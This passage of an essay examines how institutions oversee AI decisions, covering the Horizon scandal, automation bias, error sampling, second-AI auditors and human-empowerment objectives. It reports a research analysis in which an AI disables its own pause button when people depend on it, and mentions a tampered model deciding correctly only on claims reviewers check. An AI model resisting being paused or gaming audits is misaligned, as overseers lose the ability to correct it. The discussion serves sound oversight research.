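The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. Prosecutors charged another 50 to 60 people who were not convicted, and the Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters over apparent shortfalls. Families attribute 13 suicides to the losses Horizon falsely reported. Williams could not make a definitive finding about those deaths but did not rule out a connection.

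Putting things right has taken years. More than 14,000 people had received over £1.7 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution. The inquiry has yet to set out its full evidence on who knew what, and Williams (2026) said in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five volumes were still some months away.

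Horizon did mostly simple arithmetic by fixed rules and was not AI, so the case is no evidence of how often AI errs or how well people spot its errors. It does show that errors can go uncorrected for years after people have found them. Postmasters noticed the errors and staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, at least partly diagnosed them, but those who could have stopped the prosecutions did not act on what either group had found.

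The Post Office case only partly supports the staff view of capacity. The Post Office needed people who could challenge Fujitsu. But some of its employees already knew or should have known about the faults, and a company intent on protecting its brand might have ignored a whole department of engineers. Expertise helps an institution correct itself only if the experts can report faults to someone willing to listen.

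Errors may be harder to notice with AI than they were with Horizon. Double-entry accounting records each transaction in two places, so the totals must balance. An expert witness in Fraser's court explained that a single slip shows up in the next trial balance. This check misses some errors, such as a sale that a system records twice in full, but a letter refusing a benefit has no totals to check.

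The Post Office says it has since reversed the burden of proof, so it must now show that a shortfall is real and the postmaster's fault. Postmasters can dispute a figure by pressing a button in Horizon, and the company publishes known defects to them within 48 hours. A benefits agency could likewise treat a cluster of similar complaints as a suspected fault until someone rules it out.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

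Most agencies that use AI promise that a person will check its work. In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial control rooms and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that promise is weak. She argued that engineers automate a job because people make mistakes at it, then leave people the parts that the engineers don't know how to automate. Those parts are usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

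Taking over from the machine requires skills that the operator no longer gets to practise. The feedback loops at AccComp show how such a loss can build up unnoticed. Monitoring is no easier, because people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the machine was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, she can judge whether a result looks acceptable but can't properly check how the machine reached it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

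A caseworker has more time than a pilot. She can take the doctor's letter out of the file and read it twice, but whether she does depends on how many files her manager expects her to finish that day.

Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's output **automation bias**. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a caseworker approves Elena's refusal. In an error of omission, the caseworker overlooks something the machine didn't flag, such as a missing hospital report.

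*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first on their own and then with an AI's advice. The study scored each estimate by whether it was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting an error of their own 29 times and abandoning a correct judgement 38 times.

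Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of the 560 assessments. The AI's advice was right in some of those assessments, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change how often such cases occurred, but it seemed to push the experts' estimates further from the truth. These are descriptive figures from a sample that shrank when the researchers filtered the data, so the effect of time pressure in particular is tentative.

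The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. If a caseworker can approve an AI's draft with one click but has to fill in a form to overrule it, she will probably overrule too few drafts.

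Other evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker among experts doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the result and an incentive to hurry. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. Studies that did find bias among experts on such tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

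That is encouraging for the northern agency but much less so for the southern one. The southern caseworkers have a stake in the result, but they have no independent opinion that the AI's draft could contradict.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The eight experienced caseworkers should work in that order too. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A draft that points to the exact sentence in the doctor's letter is therefore more useful to a reviewer than a page of good prose.

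### How many decisions to check

Suppose 1 per cent of the agency's decisions are wrong, the share added by the faulty update. Each randomly chosen decision then has a 0.99 chance of being right, so the chance that 300 of them are all right is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Checking 300 at random therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, provided the reviewers recognise every error they see.

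If the eight caseworkers recognise only 40 per cent of the errors, each check has a 0.004 chance of finding one, and the probability of finding at least one in 300 checks falls to 70 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, they would need about 750 checks, which would take them nearly four weeks.

| Decisions that are wrong | Errors reviewers recognise | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Weeks at 200 checks a week | Wrong decisions made meanwhile |
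|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 300 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 1% | 40% | 750 | 3.75 | 75 |
| 0.1% | All | 3,000 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 7,500 | 37.5 | 75 |

Rarer errors take much longer to find, but the agency makes fewer of them each week, so about the same number of people are harmed before it is likely to have found one. That number depends on the share of claims the agency checks and the share of errors its reviewers recognise. Doubling recognition from 40 to 80 per cent helps as much as hiring eight more reviewers. The agency can measure recognition by mixing decisions it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

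Finding one error doesn't identify the fault, since any system makes occasional mistakes. Someone has to suspect a pattern, and then a smaller check can confirm it. Suppose all 20 wrong refusals come from the 100 claims a week in which a doctor expects some improvement. One in five of those decisions is then wrong, so checking 14 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding an error.

Complaints are the easiest way for the agency to find out where to look for errors. But people rarely complain about payments they shouldn't have received, so the agency also needs random checks. It should choose which claims to check only after the AI has decided them. Otherwise, someone who had tampered with the model might make it decide correctly on the claims that reviewers would see.

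### Using a second AI as the checker

The caseworkers' random checks leave 1,800 decisions a week unread. A second AI could read all of them, but it will be little help if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that those which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The best single model answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent because the weaker models outvoted the best one.

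Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can attract models that have little else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often two models share a wrong answer with how often they would be expected to, given the other models' answers. The reason for the agreement matters less to an agency, because a misleading doctor's letter that causes both its systems to err harms the claimant either way.

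Different AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

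Newer models may not make more varied errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. An agency should therefore choose a checker with a different developer and base architecture, which also makes it less likely that the same tampering has affected both models. Even then, it can't assume that two highly accurate models will make different errors.

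Voting is a poor way to use several models, but their disagreements can help people find errors. In the Colombian test, the best of the 15 models was wrong on 9.5 per cent of the questions, while all 15 were wrong on only 1.6 per cent. Some other model therefore had the correct answer for about five-sixths of the best model's mistakes. A person who looked into the disagreements could have found most of those mistakes, but would often have found that the best model was right and another was wrong.

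An AI auditor can find more errors than caseworkers even if it is no better at judging a single file, because it can read every file. Suppose it shares so many of the first AI's mistakes that it catches only 30 per cent of them. If there are 20 wrong decisions a week, it will still flag six. The caseworkers' 200 random checks will include only about two of the 20, so on average the caseworkers can't find more than about two, however good they are.

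If the second AI also questions 2 per cent of the correct decisions, the caseworkers receive about 46 flagged files a week and still have time for about 150 random checks. They need to keep making those checks because both systems erred on 14 of the wrong decisions, and neither will flag them. The random checks will find about one of these a week, which will help the agency learn what kind of mistake the two systems share.

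The second AI can also be too deferential. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. An institution could hide the first system's conclusion or tell the second to ignore it, but the same research found that suppressing such influence can also remove helpful corrections. A compromise is to have the second AI commit to its own decision before it sees the first system's. *Trusting the Tool* tests a version of this on AI auditors that look for security flaws in software.

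The agency could test whether AI auditors or caseworkers recognise more errors by giving both the same old claims with known answers. The best test cases are decisions by its own AI that a tribunal later overturned, because they are the kind of mistake the system makes. If the AI auditor recognised 60 of 100 such errors and the caseworkers 40, it would make sense to give the auditor most of the checking. But the test depends on the tribunal having reached its answers independently. If tribunals start deciding appeals with the same models, the agency will lose one of its few ways to discover what those models get wrong.

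## How an AI meant to strengthen institutions should count its own contribution

Developers usually build an agency's AI to do a task well, such as drafting correct decisions. Some researchers propose that the AI should instead increase people's power to achieve their own goals, whatever those turn out to be. Anyone designing such a system to strengthen an institution would have to decide whether the AI's help counts as part of the institution's power.

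If the AI's help counts in full, it can score well by taking over the agency's work and leaving the staff unable to do it. But an AI whose help counts for nothing gets no credit for getting thousands of claimants paid on time, and would score better by running training courses instead.

### Measuring power in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent's choices can affect what happens next. They called it **empowerment** and defined it as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and later states of the world:

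E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, and I is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The "max" means that the agent may mix its actions in whatever proportions make this figure highest.

Suppose an official has eight buttons, one for each of eight offices, and pressing a button always sends a file to its office. If she presses them equally often, anyone who doesn't know which one she pressed faces eight equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the button removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If she could reach only two offices, it would be 1 bit. If the system also sent one file in ten to the wrong one of the two, her empowerment would fall to about 0.53 bits. If the system chose an office at random whichever button she pressed, her empowerment would be zero.

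The measure does not depend on whether the outcomes matter to anyone. An official who can choose among eight fonts for a refusal letter has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as one who can choose among eight kinds of help to offer.

Empowerment appeals to people who design AI assistants because the assistant doesn't have to guess what someone wants, which it might get wrong. It can try to keep that person's options open instead. Empowerment is hard to calculate in realistic settings, though, so Du and colleagues (2020) used a substitute, the variety of final states a person would reach by acting at random. Myers and colleagues (2024) approximated empowerment with contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs of data from mismatched ones.

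### Counting the goals a person can reach

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham reintroduced goals in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which starts from all the goals a person might have. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would reach it, given how the AI itself will behave. It then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

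Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain again has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities before adding them gives reliable goals more weight. Two certain goals add up to 2, which gives 1 bit, but four goals with a 50 per cent chance each add up to only 1, which gives zero bits.

The measure also allows for human mistakes. An AI that maximised it would stop adding options when a longer list led people to choose badly, whereas an AI that maximised plain empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

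Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door that only the robot could open separated a human from some of the cells. The robot was trained only to increase the human's power, without being told where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

In that experiment, the human could still get through the door if the robot broke down afterwards. If the robot instead kept the door locked and opened it whenever she came near, she could reach nearly the same cells. Her score would then be nearly the same, as long as the calculation assumed that the robot would always be there. The southern benefits agency, whose staff only approve the AI's drafts, depends on its AI as the human in this second case depends on the robot.

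### Why a helpful AI might resist being switched off

Counting the AI's help in full can also give the AI a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analysed a simple case in which the AI can enable or disable its own pause button. The human has more power while the AI is running than while it is paused. A working button gives her a little more power, but each time she presses it she loses the AI's help for a while.

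In one calculation, her power is 100 with the AI and 90 without it. The AI left the pause button working only if the chance of her pressing it at any step was below about 1 in 11. If her power without the AI were 50, the same formula would put the limit at about 1 in 100. So the more someone depended on the AI, the less likely it would be to let her pause it. An agency that switched its AI off for regular drills would be pressing the button on purpose, and an AI with this objective might count the drills as a harm to the agency.

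Heitzig and Potham suggest that the designer could correct for this by making the AI assume that it has some chance of breaking down at every step, which should discourage it from making people depend on it. The designer could also make it assume a small chance of becoming corrupted and working to reduce people's power. These two assumptions correspond closely to withdrawal and compromise, but Heitzig and Potham only sketch them and report no tests.

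### Why adding up individuals isn't enough

Heitzig and Potham calculate a population's power from the power of its individual members, giving extra weight to those who have least. Under the setting they chose in 2025, if someone loses her last choice between two options, no gain to one other person who already has such a choice can make up for it. This rule is attractive for protecting claimants, but it is a poor way to measure an institution.

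Suppose three officials must all approve a payment, and each is equally likely to want to approve or refuse it. Any one of them can be certain of blocking the payment but has only a one in four chance of getting it made. Her squared probabilities add up to 1 + 1/16, so she has about 0.09 bits of power. Together, the three can make or refuse the payment as they like, which gives them 1 bit, but their separate scores add up to only about a quarter of that.

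Adding up individuals' options can also overstate what an institution can do. If ten caseworkers can each call on the agency's last expert for an afternoon, each has a way to get a hard claim decided today, but nine will have to wait if all ten have one.

To get round this, a footnote in the 2026 paper suggests measuring the collective power of groups by the goals their members could reach together. But 40 caseworkers form more than a trillion possible groups, so someone would have to decide which ones matter. An institution also shouldn't have as many options as possible. A benefits agency that gained the ability to refuse valid claims undetected would have more power in this sense, but nobody should want an AI to provide that ability. It makes more sense to count how much of its proper work an institution can do.

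### Three designs for one agency

Suppose an agency receives 1,200 cases a day, of which 200 are urgent, such as those of families about to lose their homes. Its staff always deal with the urgent cases first. The agency is choosing among three designs, and it expects any AI to be unavailable on 5 per cent of days.

Design A uses no AI. Design B uses AI but has caseworkers decide some cases themselves, which slows the agency down and keeps them in practice. Design C gives the AI nearly all the work.

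| Design | Cases a day with AI | Cases a day without AI | Average over all days | Urgent cases left on a day without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 250 | 962.5 | 0 |
| C | 1,200 | 40 | 1,142 | 160 |

The average for design C is 0.95 × 1,200 + 0.05 × 40 = 1,142, so an AI that maximised expected output would choose C. Making it assume that it sometimes breaks down would hardly help, because the figures already include that assumption. The AI would have to be unavailable on almost half of all days before B had the higher average. Heitzig and Potham's full objective gives extra weight to bad periods, which would count against C, but how much depends on settings somebody has to choose.

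If the agency cared only about its worst day, it would choose A, even though it would then handle only 50 more cases than under B on a day without AI, and 700 fewer on every other day.

A third rule sets a floor. The agency must be able to handle all 200 urgent cases without AI, and it picks the design with the highest average among those that can. C doesn't meet the floor, and B has a much higher average than A. The AI's help counts in full towards the agency's output but not at all towards the floor. This seems the best way for the AI to count its own contribution, because it gets credit for useful work but can't earn any by making itself indispensable for the urgent cases.

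Heitzig and Potham mention a similar idea, in which an AI could pursue some other aim on condition that people's power never fell below its starting level, although they warn that this condition might be impossible to meet. Their version would still count the AI's help as part of people's power, but an institution would have to calculate its floor with the AI switched off.

To maintain the floor, Design B leaves 200 cases untouched even on a normal day, and they would pile up. Compared with C, it gives up about 188 ordinary cases a day to save eight urgent ones, on average. It is therefore worth choosing only if an urgent case matters more than about 23 ordinary ones. That is plausible if the urgent cases are evictions and the ordinary ones are changes of address, but much less so if the ordinary cases also involve people waiting for money.

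The agency could also try to bring C up to the floor. If a caseworker can decide five cases a day by hand, C would need 32 more caseworkers to cover the missing 160. They would need regular cases to stay in practice, so the agency would be paying 32 salaries mainly to cover one day in 20. Whether this is better than B depends on what the salaries cost and how much harm the 200 untouched cases do.

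### Who sets the floor and the probability

The AI shouldn't set the floor or decide which cases fall under it. If the AI decides which cases are urgent, it can meet the floor by labelling fewer cases as urgent. The agency also shouldn't rely on the AI's estimate of how staff would cope without it. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could give an AI a convenient but inaccurate picture of the world, particularly of how people behave. The agency can avoid this problem by switching the AI off and counting the cases.

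The agency's managers know the work best, but a low floor saves them money. The floor determines who gets help when things go wrong, so a legislature or regulator has a better claim to set it. Britain's nuclear regulator does this when it requires operators to keep enough competent staff of their own. *HAIF* and similar management frameworks can help an agency meet a floor, but they can't determine how much hardship is acceptable.

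*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) takes a similar view of people who work with AI. It proposes aiming for "governable dependence", which is dependence that others can observe, that suits the person's role, and that preserves the abilities the role still needs. The framework is meant to track how those abilities change, but it doesn't specify which ones to preserve.

The probability is harder to set, and the supplier has an obvious interest in a low figure. Records of past outages help with technical faults, but no one could have used them to predict the government orders that cut off Claude models in 2026. The choice also depends heavily on this figure. If the AI were unavailable on 1 per cent of days instead of 5, B would be worth choosing only if an urgent case mattered more than about 123 ordinary ones.

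Even the right percentage doesn't reflect how long each interruption lasts. Five per cent of a year is about 18 days, which could be scattered single days or one long interruption. The average output is the same either way, but with scattered days C's urgent cases would wait until the next morning, whereas by the end of an 18-day interruption 2,880 of them would be waiting. A floor is useful partly because the agency can apply it without knowing the exact probability, but someone still has to specify how many days in a row the agency must be able to meet it.

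### Capacity impact statements

A floor expressed in cases a day says little about whether staff can judge a hard case or explain a refusal. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, proposes a short written record, called a **capacity impact statement**, that would cover such abilities. An institution would fill it in when it buys or reviews a system. It has five parts, which the southern agency might complete like this:

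1. *The practice that is changing, and who is responsible for it.* Caseworkers will stop weighing doctors' letters and will approve the AI's drafts.
2. *The ability that the old practice developed or demonstrated.* Caseworkers learned to judge what medical evidence proves.
3. *Who needs that ability or relies on it.* Reviewers need it to find errors, and claimants rely on it when they ask for reasons.
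4. *How the new arrangement keeps the ability in use, and how anyone would know.* Each caseworker will decide ten claims a month before seeing the drafts, and the agency will compare the results with later appeals.
5. *What would trigger a review.* The agency will reconsider the arrangement if caseworkers can't explain one in ten of a sample of refusals.

Yao's example is a university essay meant to show whether a student can judge sources. Once AI can find and summarise the sources, a good essay no longer shows this, so the university might ask the student to defend her choices and answer an objection she hasn't seen. If essays improved while students repeatedly failed to defend them, the university would have to change the task.

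The argument behind the statement doesn't depend on AI failing. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone has specified it. People would still have to decide what the task is for, give reasons that others can test, hear challenges, and change or abandon the system if it no longer served its purpose. The practices that maintain these abilities can disappear while the output still looks good, which Yao calls "capacity dissolution". An agency could therefore pass every test of its floor even if nobody there remembered that the rules could be different.

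One objection is that this gives every profession an excuse to preserve its old routines. Yao accepts this danger and doesn't want people to keep doing work by hand for its own sake. The concern about relying on AI is strongest where the work has serious consequences, where others take the result as evidence of human or institutional judgement, and where the people affected need a way to get reasons or a remedy. A disability decision meets all three conditions, unlike a casual message written with autocomplete, which meets none.

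A capacity impact statement records judgements and isn't a validated scale. Yao offers no evidence that institutions that wrote one would keep more of their abilities, and acknowledges that it could become an empty compliance exercise. The fifth part is the best protection against that, provided an outsider can check the trigger.

### Can the institution take the work back?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose a test of whether an institution can still reverse its decision to delegate. They look for fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures. Like Tran's idea of retained option value, the test requires more than a formal right to withdraw the work.

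An agency could run the test on one task at a time by handing the task back to its staff for a week and recording how long they took to start, how many cases they decided and how many they got wrong. Design B should pass for urgent cases. Design C would fail even if the contract let the agency cancel the AI at a day's notice.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, requires that a team can return any task to people without difficulty or stigma, on the grounds that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more. A manager who had praised the AI in public might otherwise be embarrassed to give a task back to her staff. Each team also keeps a register of what it has delegated, how much freedom the AI has, why, and how well the AI has done. The register would show how far delegation had gone, which is easy to miss when each step is small.

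### Gradual disempowerment

All these checks apply to one institution at a time. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could lose control of its institutions even if no AI seized power. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more work, institutions will depend less on people and so have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect deliberate means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, to weaken. Losing control in one area could speed up its loss in another, since economic power influences politics and culture. They think the loss of control could be permanent.

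Their argument shows that an agency could meet its floor, and so still cope with an outage, while its staff lost most of their power to object. Handling all 1,200 cases by hand would take 240 caseworkers, and if they refused to carry out an unlawful order, the agency would stop. If the agency replaced most of them with AI, it could meet its floor with 40 caseworkers, but the AI could go on deciding all 1,200 cases even if those 40 refused the same order.

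One reply is that delegation doesn't necessarily lead to a permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a series of reasonable decisions to delegate could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise what AI does. But they count the result as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to restore it. People may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. This is a fair standard of proof, but it doesn't help people if the evidence arrives only after these safeguards are gone.

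Another reply is that governments serve people partly because courts and elections constrain them, not only because they need people's labour. Norway's government takes a large income from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and the country remains a democracy. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that a country would want those institutions to be secure before AI did most of the work.

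AI that aims to protect people's power might be part of the answer, but it would need a measure that recognises collective power. Suppose a million voters choose between two parties in a close election. Whatever any one voter does, each party has about a 50 per cent chance of winning. If those two results are the only goals counted, the voter's squared probabilities on Heitzig and Potham's measure add up to a half, so her power is about −1 bit. If someone abolished the election and installed one party permanently, one result would be certain and her power would rise to 0 bits. The full calculation would include her other goals, many of which the new rulers might obstruct, but her vote would add almost nothing to her measured power. Measured as a group, the voters can choose either party, which gives them 1 bit of power, and they would lose it if the election were abolished.
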